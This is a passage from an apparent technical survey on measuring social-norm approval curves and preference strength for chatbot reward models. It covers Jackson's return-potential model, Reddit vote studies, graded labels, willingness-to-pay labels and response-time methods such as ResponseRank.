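*Crystallization* is agreement between raters. To measure it, Jackson squared the gap between two raters' ratings at each step, added the squares, and averaged the totals over all pairs of raters. A lower average means more agreement. Here the totals are 39 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 42 for B and C, so the average is 30. This average is always twice the sum of the sample variances at the five steps, which here is 4 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 15.

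Raters A and B have the same preferred point, but B is much stricter, so they are almost as far apart on this index as B and C. The index therefore combines disagreement about which behavior is best with disagreement about how much deviation from it matters, and noise in the raters' judgments also affects it.

Several of the measures change if the researcher merely extends the list of steps. Suppose the same raters also judge a 600-word reply and give it −2, −4 and −3:

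| Measure | Five steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Point of maximum return | 200 words | 200 words |
| Range of tolerable behavior | 242 words, 60% of the dimension | 242 words, 48% of the dimension |
| Intensity | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Potential return difference | +1 | −2 |
| Crystallization index | 30 | 32 |

The group now seems to rely on punishment, although nobody has changed their mind. The preferred point and the slopes between the original steps stay the same, and these matter most for a reward.

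However, the group's slope may not reflect each person's strictness. Between 200 and 300 words, A's approval falls by 1 and B's by 4, while C's rises by 2. The mean falls by 1, so the group's curve doesn't show B's sharp drop. Measuring each person's slope before averaging is safer.

Jackson thought a norm needs both high intensity and strong agreement, since people often agree most about things none of them care about. In some of the hospitals, staff felt strongly about authority where they disagreed but not where they agreed. Strong feeling in a set of ratings is therefore a poor sign that the raters want the same thing. Averaging would tend to hide this pattern, because opposing views cancel and pull the mean curve toward zero.

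Jackson also used the curve to distinguish rights from duties. If someone has a right to do something, others accept it without much enthusiasm, so approval stays low but positive up to a limit and then drops steeply. If someone has a duty, others strongly disapprove when they leave it out, approve when they do it, and may approve even more when they do more. Jackson expected these shapes rather than finding them by averaging his data, but they fit some familiar features of chatbot replies. Few people admire a joke in an answer about tax, but most will tolerate one, though not several. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction is more like a duty. Neither curve resembles the symmetrical quadratic of the earlier sections, and the preferred point on a duty curve may lie at the end of the scale.

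### Agreement, obligation and sanctions

Park managers adopted Jackson's method to decide how much crowding or trail damage to allow. They might ask hikers how acceptable it would be to meet various numbers of other groups in a day, and set the limit where the average rating crosses from acceptable to unacceptable. *Norm Crystallization* (2009) combines 1,151 questions of this kind from surveys in 18 US national parks.

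That paper replaces the usual measures of spread with an index by the political scientist Cees van der Eijk. If the answers occupy S neighboring categories out of K in equal numbers, agreement is

A = 1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)

so A is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers spread evenly over the whole scale. For other patterns the calculation splits the answers into layers and averages them, and it falls as low as −1 when people gather at opposite ends. Unlike the standard deviation, the index has the same limits on scales of any length.

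Agreement averaged 0.53 across all the questions, which is fairly high. Respondents agreed more about what they preferred than about what was minimally acceptable. In the 826 questions that asked people to rate every step of the range, agreement averaged 0.63 for the first third of the steps, 0.41 for the middle third and 0.48 for the last. The low agreement in the middle makes a tolerated range harder to find, because its edge often lies there, between conditions that are clearly fine and those that are clearly bad.

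Other researchers doubted that such ratings measure norms at all. Heywood's *Social regularities in outdoor recreation* (1996) objects that park researchers used Jackson's model without words of obligation such as "should" or "must", so a low rating might express only a taste. It also objects that they did not measure *sanctions*, the penalties that make a norm affect behavior. Heywood suggests asking about guilt, anger, anxiety and pressure from the group.

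The first objection matters less for a reward signal than for sociology. A developer choosing the length of a reply wants to know what people like, even if nobody thinks a chatbot ought to write 200 words. The objection matters more for caution or honesty, where someone may enjoy a reply that they think the system should not have given. A single approval scale would combine their enjoyment and disapproval in one rating.

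The second objection applies to strictness on any dimension, since a rater gives up nothing by ticking "disapprove highly". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behavior as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. Sanctions are harder to record than ratings, partly because they take many forms. In *SCENE* (2026), language models joined group chats in which scripted characters objected when a model broke an unstated rule. The models corrected themselves in 80.4% of cases after a direct rebuke, but in only 61.4% after mocking imitation. A system that learned from sanctions might therefore miss disapproval expressed as sarcasm and judge the group to be tolerant.

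### Paying to punish

Economists have measured disapproval by how much people will pay to punish others. In one version of their experiment, a first player has 10 units of money and decides how many to give to a second player. A third player, who gains nothing either way, can pay 0, 1 or 2 units to punish the first, who loses three units for each one spent. The third player must decide in advance how much to spend on punishment for each of the 11 possible gifts, from 0 to 10 units. Each person's decisions form a curve, as in Jackson's questionnaire, but measured in money instead of ratings.

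The slope of such a curve is the extra punishment for each extra unit that the first player keeps. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, describe early experiments by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which many onlookers punished selfish players, but not enough to make selfishness unprofitable. If keeping everything still pays, the slope must average less than one unit of fines for each extra unit kept. Where each unit spent takes three from the offender, the onlookers' spending must rise by less than a third of a unit. In both these experiments and those of Carpenter and Matthews, onlookers also punished less than the people whom the selfish player had shortchanged. The selfish players faced only one onlooker, however, and several together might have made selfishness unprofitable.

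The slope is probably not constant. In another experiment, the first player could take money from the second as well as give it. More onlookers punished taking than punished the most selfish choice in a game that allowed only giving, and their punishments were harsher. Taking is a larger departure from fairness than giving nothing, but people may also object to taking in itself.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) simulates societies of language-model agents that contribute to a shared effort and evaluate one another. Regressing evaluation on undercontribution gave a coefficient of −0.184, with a standard error of 0.005. The estimate is precise, but it describes agents, not people, and gives only an average slope. A society that ignored small shortfalls and condemned large ones could produce the same coefficient as one that penalized every shortfall in proportion to its size.

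Punishment is also a doubtful measure of what people think is right. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran the same games with villagers in Fiji and students at Emory University in Atlanta. The villagers were much less willing to punish, and most of them accepted offers of zero. Someone who accepts nothing may still find the offer unfair and have reasons not to make trouble. The amount a person pays to object depends on their disapproval, but also on the price, on their income and on local views about who may punish whom. (A later section covers payment as a measure of preference strength.)

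### Tight and loose cultures

Research on whole societies has combined how wide a range of behavior they tolerate with how severely they respond to deviance. In 1968 the anthropologist Pertti Pelto compared more than 20 traditional societies. He called them "tight" if they had strong norms, formal manners and severe punishments, and "loose" if they tolerated more deviance.

Psychologists later surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations about the strength of the norms around them. Austria, Germany and South Korea scored as relatively tight, while Brazil, New Zealand and the United States were looser. To compare US states, researchers built an index from public records. It included rates of execution and corporal punishment in schools, penalties for marijuana, the share of counties that ban alcohol, the legality of same-sex civil unions, the strength of religious institutions and the size of the foreign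 population.

This index includes measures of both quantities. Execution rates partly indicate how harshly a state responds to serious violations, while a ban on alcohol narrows what it permits. The components correlated well enough that the researchers treated tightness as one dimension. This is some evidence that narrow ranges and harsh responses go together across societies. If the same were true of individual raters, a reward that mixed the two would do less harm.

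A developer who used national tightness scores to guess how strict individual raters are would be going well beyond the evidence. In the psychological theory behind those scores, "tight" and "loose" describe only cultures, not people. Even in a tight country, one reviewer may accept a wide range of lengths and object strongly to anything outside it.

### Votes in place of ratings

Questionnaires are slow, but online communities produce approval data all the time. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to draw Jackson's curves from votes on Reddit, where members of topical communities vote comments up or down. It studied 13 communities concerned with gender, politics, science and finance, and six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor, formality and verbosity.

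Formal comments tend to differ from casual ones in content as well as tone, so raw votes cannot isolate the effect of formality. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each comment at five levels of one dimension, for example from very casual to very formal, while keeping the meaning. A second model, trained on the community's past votes, predicted a score for each version. In their illustration, "ty!" has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2, while "thank you" has a formality of 0.4 and a predicted score of 5. Dividing the 3-point difference in score by the 0.2 difference in formality gives a slope of 15 points per unit of formality.

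Some of the resulting curves appear to show a range of tolerated behavior, with approval falling steeply on one side. In the politics communities, predicted approval was almost the same for neutral and formal comments, then dropped sharply as comments became more casual. A list of favorite comments would not reveal this pattern.

After automatic filters had removed a third of the rewrites, people familiar with the communities judged 86% to have at least roughly the same meaning as the originals. They thought 71% could plausibly appear in the community, compared with 91% of the originals. The researchers' own measuring model detected a change in the requested direction in 91% of cases for verbosity but only 64% for sarcasm. A flat curve for sarcasm may therefore mean either that the community doesn't mind sarcasm or that the rewrites didn't change it much.

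For most of the dimensions, a model places a comment on the horizontal axis by comparing it with others and recording how often it comes out as, say, the more formal of the two. This makes the position closer to a rank than to a distance, which is a weakness because both the slope and the width of a range then depend on which comments are in the pool.

Park and colleagues also changed two of Jackson's measures while keeping the names. Their formula for intensity averages signed predicted scores, so approval and disapproval can cancel. Jackson defined crystallization as agreement between people about the same act, but they define it as the inverse of the variance between the scores of different comments. A community whose members agree perfectly that some formal comments are excellent and others terrible would therefore have low crystallization by the newer definition.

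Votes leave out a good deal that a rating contains:

- A vote has no strength. Each member can add or subtract one point, so a low score may come from a few furious readers or many slightly bored ones, and a steep curve may reflect how many people object instead of how much each one minds.
- A score of zero isn't indifference, because the comment may have had no readers. This weakens any estimate of the tolerated range or the potential return difference, which both need a true zero.
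- Timing matters a great deal. Given only the text of two comments, Park and colleagues' model picked the higher-scoring one 61.7% of the time. Adding the title of the post raised this to 66.1%, and adding the time of posting raised it to 73.9%.
- People copy one another. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, list such bandwagon effects, along with visibility, among the reasons that scores confuse quality with popularity.

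Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for a community's voters. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, half from the top 5% by score and half from below the 70th percentile. With simple prompts, the models missed over 80% of the comments that the communities valued. When GPT-4o erred, it often rejected short, witty or profane comments as low-effort. The prompt's wording may explain part of the failure. The models had to judge whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a literal reading would produce too few positive answers. Still, smaller models trained on each community's own votes did clearly better. The prompted models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are now well behind the best available.

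*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor to *VALUESCOPE*, predicts votes better but does not show how approval changes with the level of an attribute. It also uses controlled rewrites, for 19 attributes that include ten basic human values such as security and tradition. Li, Sclar and colleagues used pairs of rewrites to train small models to recognize more or less of each attribute, then trained a larger model to predict which of two comments a community would prefer. Across 45 communities, its predictions were 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o's. The method also gives each attribute a weight for each community, and these weights indicated that a forum for historians values verbosity. The weight does not show how long an answer should be there, or how much longer it could get before approval dropped.

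### Designing the questionnaire

Approval curves for chatbot replies commonly use five or six steps, but the range the steps cover matters more than their number. The steps should continue in both directions until raters disapprove. In the table above, rater A still approves of the shortest reply, so the lower edge of A's range is unknown. The rating scale can also be too narrow. Rater B gives the lowest possible score at 500 words, so any further loss of approval would not show up in the ratings. Extra steps near a likely edge help to locate it, as long as the slope is calculated per word rather than per step.

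The replies at each step should differ only in the behavior being studied, which is hard to arrange. A longer reply, for example, usually contains more information, and padding a reply to avoid this makes it worse in a different way. Writing several versions at each length and averaging over them reduces the problem. Raters should judge real replies, not descriptions like "a fairly blunt answer". In the park surveys, showing or playing examples of the conditions raised agreement more than any other factor the researchers examined. Mixing the steps with unrelated replies is probably also better, because raters who see the whole series together will guess what it is testing and may give tidier answers than they would in practice.

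The rating scale matters less than the wording of the question. In the parks, each additional answer category lowered agreement by only about 0.01, whereas "prefer", "accept" and "should" elicit different judgments. "Which length do you prefer?" is an easy way to find the preferred point, but finding the edge of the acceptable range requires a question about acceptability. For dimensions such as caution, a separate question about what the system ought to do would distinguish obligation from taste.

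Averaging over prompts with different preferred points can look like wide tolerance, just as pooling different reviewers can. The most approved behavior in Jackson's hospitals changed with the kind of problem, and the best length for a reply surely changes with the question. Using the same steps for many prompts, as Jackson did in the hospitals, lets researchers draw a separate curve for each kind of prompt.

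Raters' time is the main limit. Five replies ranging from 100 to 500 words total 1,500 words, which take six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater can therefore get through about ten prompts in an hour, compared with Jackson's 42 situations. Measuring judgment noise adds more time because it requires asking some of the same people again.

Language models might save some of this work. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviors would be in 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the actual averages than any single participant's ratings were. The comparison favored the model, which had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Some of the model's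 estimates were also far off. On a scale from 0 to 9, it estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while the actual average was 6.43. Different models tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging over several would not remove them.

A good estimate of the average also doesn't show how individual curves differ. A developer could reasonably use a language model to find where approval is likely to change and place the steps there, but would still need responses from people to measure how strict those people are.

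## Measuring how strongly people prefer one reply to another

Rating a whole series of replies takes a lot of reading. It takes less reading to keep comparing pairs and measure how much better the chosen reply is. This preference strength is the difference between two values on the approval curve, A(b₁) − A(b₂), so several strengths together should show how steep the curve is.

Suppose a reviewer with a quadratic curve prefers 200 words to 300 by 1 unit of approval, and 300 words to 400 by 3 units. Dividing each preference strength by the difference in length gives k(b₁ + b₂ − 2m), so k(500 − 2m) = 0.01 and k(700 − 2m) = 0.03. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives k = 0.0001, and then m = 200. This is the tolerant reviewer from the first section. The strict reviewer would report strengths of 25 and 75, which give the same m but k = 0.0025.

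A third strength tests the assumed shape. If the tolerant reviewer had the flat-band curve instead, the first two strengths would be 0 and 1, and a quadratic with m = 250 and k = 0.00005 would fit them perfectly. But that quadratic implies that the reviewer prefers 200 words to 100 by 1 unit, although the reviewer likes both equally.

These calculations assume that both reviewers mean the same thing by a unit. Methods for measuring strength of preference differ mainly in where the unit comes from.

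| Signal | What people do | What turns it into a number | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded label | Answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" | Boundaries between the labels, chosen or estimated | Small |
| Willingness to pay | State the most they would pay for the better reply | Every dollar is worth the same | 6–10% more time per label |
| Response time | Nothing extra | Stronger preferences lead to faster choices | Almost none |
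| Agreement | Several people judge each pair | More agreement means a stronger preference | Several times as many judgments |
| Ranked comparisons | Say which of two preferences is stronger, or let a program sort them by another signal | The order of the differences is consistent | Up to twice the reading |

### Graded labels

The simplest method is to give annotators more than two options. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected graded labels for its HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators read two replies to a prompt and called one slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could answer that neither reply was valid. Three to five people judged each pair.

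The annotators often disagreed about which reply was better or by how much. Their raw labels scored 0.489 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those labels were more than two points apart. Agreement rose to 0.843, but selecting similar labels would raise the score regardless of what the annotators thought. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, though some of these would have shown which differences between replies don't affect approval.

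To train on graded labels, developers have to turn the labels' words into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to do this. Here, Δ is the gap between the preferred reply's score and the other reply's score.

- The *margin loss*, −log σ(Δ − g), subtracts a margin g from the gap. The developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for labels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".
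- The *scaled loss*, −g log σ(Δ), multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1.
- *Soft labels* treat each label as a choice rate, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes two replies' scores apart. For a pair with the top label and equal scores, the slope is 0.50 under the ordinary loss, 0.95 under the margin loss and 1.50 under the scaled loss. Once the gap reaches 3, the slopes are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.14. So the margin loss keeps widening the gap, while the scaled loss mainly gives the pair priority early on. Neither limits the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even for a "slightly better" pair. Soft labels set a target, because their loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 for a rate of 95% and 0.6 for a rate of 65%.

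When developers use the margin loss or soft labels, the numbers they pick help determine how steep the learned curve is. Khorasani and colleagues space the margins equally by default, which assumes that every pair of adjacent labels is the same distance apart.

Using the labels of preference strength has helped a little. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two replies higher. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. Chatbots trained by direct preference optimization with the three losses scored about the same on Arena Hard, a test in which a language model judges replies (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points).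 But RewardBench checks only which reply scores higher, so these results don't show that the score gaps match the strengths people reported.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested that more directly. They estimated the boundaries between labels from the data instead of choosing margins. In their model, an annotator perceives the score gap plus some noise and gives the label for the interval where the total falls. If the boundaries above zero are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a true gap of 2 produces "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20%, a tie 11% and a preference for the other reply 8%.

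On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, this method predicted the exact label, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Among reward models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, with boundaries fitted afterwards, the best predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. So the losses that use fixed numbers had not produced gaps that match the labels. The new method's gains in choosing the better reply were less consistent. Its main version had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of base model and dataset.

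The scale of the scores is still arbitrary. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair between the right boundaries, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore add a penalty on large boundaries, and the size of that penalty helps set the steepness of the curve. The penalty may also account for part of the 87% drop they report in the average score gap on pairs that the model ranked wrongly, since scores on a smaller scale have smaller gaps.

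In principle, graded labels can separate strictness from consistency, which plain choices cannot do. The tolerant reviewer (β = 2) and the strict reviewer (β = 0.08) both choose 200 words over 300 in 88% of cases. Suppose both answer "much better" when the difference they perceive, including noise, is over 3 units of approval. The tolerant reviewer, whose approval differs by 1 unit between the two lengths, would give that answer 2% of the time, while the strict reviewer, whose approval differs by 25 units, would give it 85% of the time.

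However, the strict reviewer may reserve "much better" for differences above 75 units. Their rate then also falls to 2%. If all their boundaries are 25 times as high as the other reviewer's, the two give the same labels at the same rates on every pair of lengths. Graded labels therefore measure strictness relative to what each person calls a large difference.

### Why choices alone can pick the wrong model

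Money might provide a common unit for measuring how strongly people prefer a reply. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choices alone are not enough, and they argue for asking people how much money a better reply is worth to them.

Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question, model B writes the better poem, and the two models are otherwise identical. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers A, while another cares more about the poem and prefers B. They agree about which reply to each prompt is better, so they answer every comparison the same way. An algorithm given only those answers has to select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only ordinal choices, which show which reply someone prefers but not how strongly, can always select the preferred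 model.

Differences in strictness cause the same problem. Two developers may both want tax answers and poems to be 200 words long, but one may be strict about tax answers and the other about poems. If one model gets only the tax answers' length right and another gets only the poems' length right, choices between replies don't show which model each developer would prefer.

The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes that choices contain no noise. Real choices are noisy, so how often people choose one reply over another carries some information about how strongly they prefer it. But, as Whitfill and Slocum argue, this rate can be a poor guide to importance even when there are enough repeated answers to estimate it. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling error over the same reply with one, and about as many would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice,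 although the medical error matters far more.

Choice rates also measure strong preferences very imprecisely, as *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows for the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B each beat reply C 99% of the time, the model predicts an even split between A and B. If A's rate rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that A beats B 91% of the time. Telling 99% from 99.9% would take thousands of comparisons.

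The theorem covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. A developer could settle the example at once by comparing the two models as wholes, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that someone might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people to pick the better of two replies and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. They fit the reward to these payments by minimizing the squared error

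Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ′) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − wᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the payment for moving from reply yᵢ to reply yᵢ′. Training then maximizes the average reward. They prove that, with payments for every pair of replies to every prompt, this procedure always selects the preferred model. The proof assumes that the value of a model is a sum over prompts and that utility is linear in money, so that one $5 improvement is worth exactly as much as five $1 improvements. Their version of direct preference optimization fits the payments in the same way.

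The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgments by five hired labelers, using conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that stating a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time for each label. In one example with a high payment (6.34), one model fully answered a question about data structures, while the other returned only a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low payment (0.13), both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and one was a little more formal.

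The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If labelers overstate every payment by the same factor, the ratios between payments stay the same. But a labeler might overstate the value of fixing a dangerous answer, because a high figure seems responsible, and not overstate the value of fixing a clumsy sentence. The labelers were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they had little personal stake in the answers.

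The assumption that value is linear in money is most doubtful for large differences. Someone might pay a dollar to improve each of five poems and still not consider those improvements together equal to removing one error they would pay $5 to remove. A person's budget also limits the dollar value they can give to removing a very serious error. Some labelers also valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars, and the dataset mixes the two kinds of answer.

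To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. This prevents a labeler who names large sums from dominating, but it also removes differences in overall strictness. If the tolerant reviewer would pay $1 and $3 for two improvements in length and the strict reviewer would pay $25 and $75, dividing makes their payments identical. It would also remove the difference between two equally strict people if one offered more because they were twice as rich. The divided payments still show which prompts and behavior dimensions each person is relatively strict about.

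Each item in the training data came from a single labeler. On a small separate set, labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

### Did the payments help?

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on payments and another on choices, then used each model to predict payments from the difference in implied reward between the two replies in each held-out pair. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. The comparison favors this model because only it was trained to reduce that error.

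The result also depends on how Whitfill and Slocum matched the scales, since choices produce rewards in log-odds, not dollars. Suppose the true payments are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have the right proportions but a mean squared error of 4.67, while predicting 2 every time gives an error of only 0.67. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model, which removes most but not all of this problem. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the payments and the same spread, shrinking the predictions toward zero would cut the error by 35% without adding any information.

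With equal spreads and no negative correlation, shrinking could cut the error by at most half. The reported reduction is slightly larger, so if the spreads also matched on the held-out pairs, the payments did add some information about strength. Comparing correlations, which ignore scale, would have been a cleaner test. (A later section describes a measure of this kind.)

The best evidence comes from a small experiment that avoids matching scales between people. Labelers gave choices and payments for three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments put more weight on the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where payments were right 91.67% of the time and choices 33.33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a labeler could like both models equally.)

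This suggests that people's stated payments roughly add up as the theory requires, at least over three prompts. However, choices were usually sufficient, even though by the theorem they cannot always be. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences. Training on the exact differences in reward produced a chatbot with a 50% higher average reward than training on choices did. The chatbot trained on differences also did better after 2,000 steps than the one trained on choices did after 14,000. Human payments would be noisier than these exact differences, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

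In the third experiment they trained chatbots on CardinalPrefs itself:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labelers on the better reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
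| Wins on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment-trained model did better where people cared more and worse on style, as one would hope if training has to sacrifice something. But both models agreed with the labelers barely more often than chance. The win rate rose by 55% in relative terms, which is only about two more wins per hundred comparisons. The benefit also varied with the drift penalty. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the payment-weighted figures were 47.2% for the choice-trained model and 75.6% for the payment-trained model. With a penalty 2.5 times as strong, they were 22.8% and 28.2%.

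### Response time and agreement

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Labeling software can easily record how long each decision takes, and a *drift-diffusion model* from cognitive psychology can be used to estimate preference strength from those times. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance of evidence reaches a boundary for one of them.

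*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries at ½ and −½ and lets the balance drift at a speed equal to the reward gap Δ. The chance of choosing the better reply is then σ(Δ), as in Bradley–Terry, and the average time is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ). If +1 stands for choosing one reply and −1 for choosing the other, the average choice is tanh(Δ/2), so

average choice / average time = 2Δ

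For strong preferences, response time is more informative than the choice. When the reward gap between two replies rises from 3 to 6, the chance of choosing the better reply rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average response time falls by 45%. The same paper proves that a model can adapt to every new person's reward using choices and response times together, but not choices alone.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same decision boundaries, meaning they need the same amount of evidence before choosing, but cautious people wait for more evidence than hasty ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss function that keeps small errors in the estimated timing model from biasing the learned reward. Even with perfect timing data, a quick choice could come from a strict reviewer or from a tolerant one who sees the difference between the replies very clearly.

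In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) examined response times in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of replies. They used agreement among the four as a stand-in for the true strength of preference. Among judgments by the same annotator, the correlation between time and agreement was typically only −0.08, while that between time and text length was 0.47. The recorded times also included time spent on extra questions about each choice.

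Response time is an especially poor measure of preference strength in studies of reply length. At 250 words a minute, reading replies of 300 and 400 words takes almost three minutes, while reading replies of 100 and 200 words takes just over one. If slower choices are taken to indicate weaker preferences, someone who feels equally strongly about both pairs would appear to care less about the longer one.

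Kaufmann and colleagues measure agreement by counting each clear preference as 1 and each slight one as ½, with a minus sign if it goes against the chosen reply, and taking the average. Three clear preferences for a reply and one slight preference against it give (3 − ½)/4 = 0.625. Treating this average as a measure of strength assumes that people feel strongly about the preferences most of them share, which isn't always true. The hospital staff in Jackson's study sometimes felt most strongly where they disagreed. People could also agree perfectly about a spelling error without caring much about it, while a blunt reply could divide people who all feel strongly about it.

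### Ranking the comparisons

It may be easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows that, under certain conditions, an ordering of differences in utility is enough to construct a utility scale. The scale is fixed up to a positive linear transformation, so any two scales that fit the ordering are related by A′ = aA + c, with a > 0.

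We can see why by building the scale through repeated halving. We assign the value 0 to a 400-word reply and 1 to a 200-word reply, then find the length at which the improvement from 400 words to that length equals the improvement from that length to 200 words. A reply of that length must have the value ½. For the tolerant reviewer with a quadratic curve, it has 341 words. Halving each part again puts ¼ at 373 words and ¾ at 300. Repeating this fixes the whole curve between the two starting points, whose values were the only arbitrary ones.

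This method requires enough replies to find the halfway points, at least approximately. Differences must also add up consistently, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. Someone who would not accept one dangerous answer for any number of improvements in style violates the last condition.

The strict reviewer's halfway point is also 341 words, because the two reviewers' quadratic curves differ only in the multiplier a, which the ordering does not determine. With the flat-band curves, their halfway points are 350 and 310 words, so the ordering does distinguish them. We can infer the shape of a person's curve from the ordering and, if the comparisons cover two dimensions, how strict the person is about one relative to the other, but not how strict they are overall compared with someone else.

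Researchers can ask for such orderings directly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method in which people see two pairs, pick the pair that is easier to tell apart, and then judge that pair. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates why this information matters with an agent that can take a good path, a bad path or a slightly worse one. A complete list of choices ranks the three paths correctly but doesn't show that the second and third are nearly as bad as each other. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that, in the 2024 paper's method, people sort options into tiers and state how large the gaps between tiers are, for example that one gap is twice another.

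ResponseRank gets the ordering from signals that are already in the data, in four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by putting each annotator's comparisons together.
2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from strongest to weakest, for example from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed score of 0, called an anchor, to the bottom of each list.
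4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

For the last step it uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing the top item, then the next, and so on. Each item's chance of being next is proportional to e^s, where s is its score. Here each item is a whole comparison, and s is the reward of the preferred reply minus the reward of the other. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂,

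P = e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the ranking has a probability of 49%. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, the probability falls to 22%. The anchor makes the ranking more probable when the gaps are positive, so the model also learns which reply in each pair people preferred. With one comparison in the list, the formula becomes e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which is Bradley–Terry. Comparisons without a strength signal can therefore be treated as lists of one and used in the same training run.

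Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with simulated response times, in five groups that worked at very different speeds. It matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61–83% of the data. When response times depended only on preference strength and the group's speed, ResponseRank predicted 82.1% of choices, compared with 77.7% for Bradley–Terry. Its accuracy fell to 73.3% without the grouping. When they generated choices and times with a noisier drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank's lead was smaller, at 77.7% compared with 76.3%.

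On MultiPref they compared several signals, using a harder version of RewardBench to test the reward models:

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |

Only agreement clearly helped. The gain from stated strength was within the range expected by chance, partly because a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label. Response time did no better than a random order.

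With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched the ordinary fit using about 30% fewer pairs. But it needed nearly three times as many judgments, because computing agreement took four judgments per pair instead of one. ResponseRank still used those judgments better than soft labels did. Training Bradley–Terry on the same agreement scores raised the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. ResponseRank also depends on a fairly clean signal. With half of the agreement scores shuffled, the version with full-length rankings did worse than Bradley–Terry, though rankings of two comparisons withstood noise much better.

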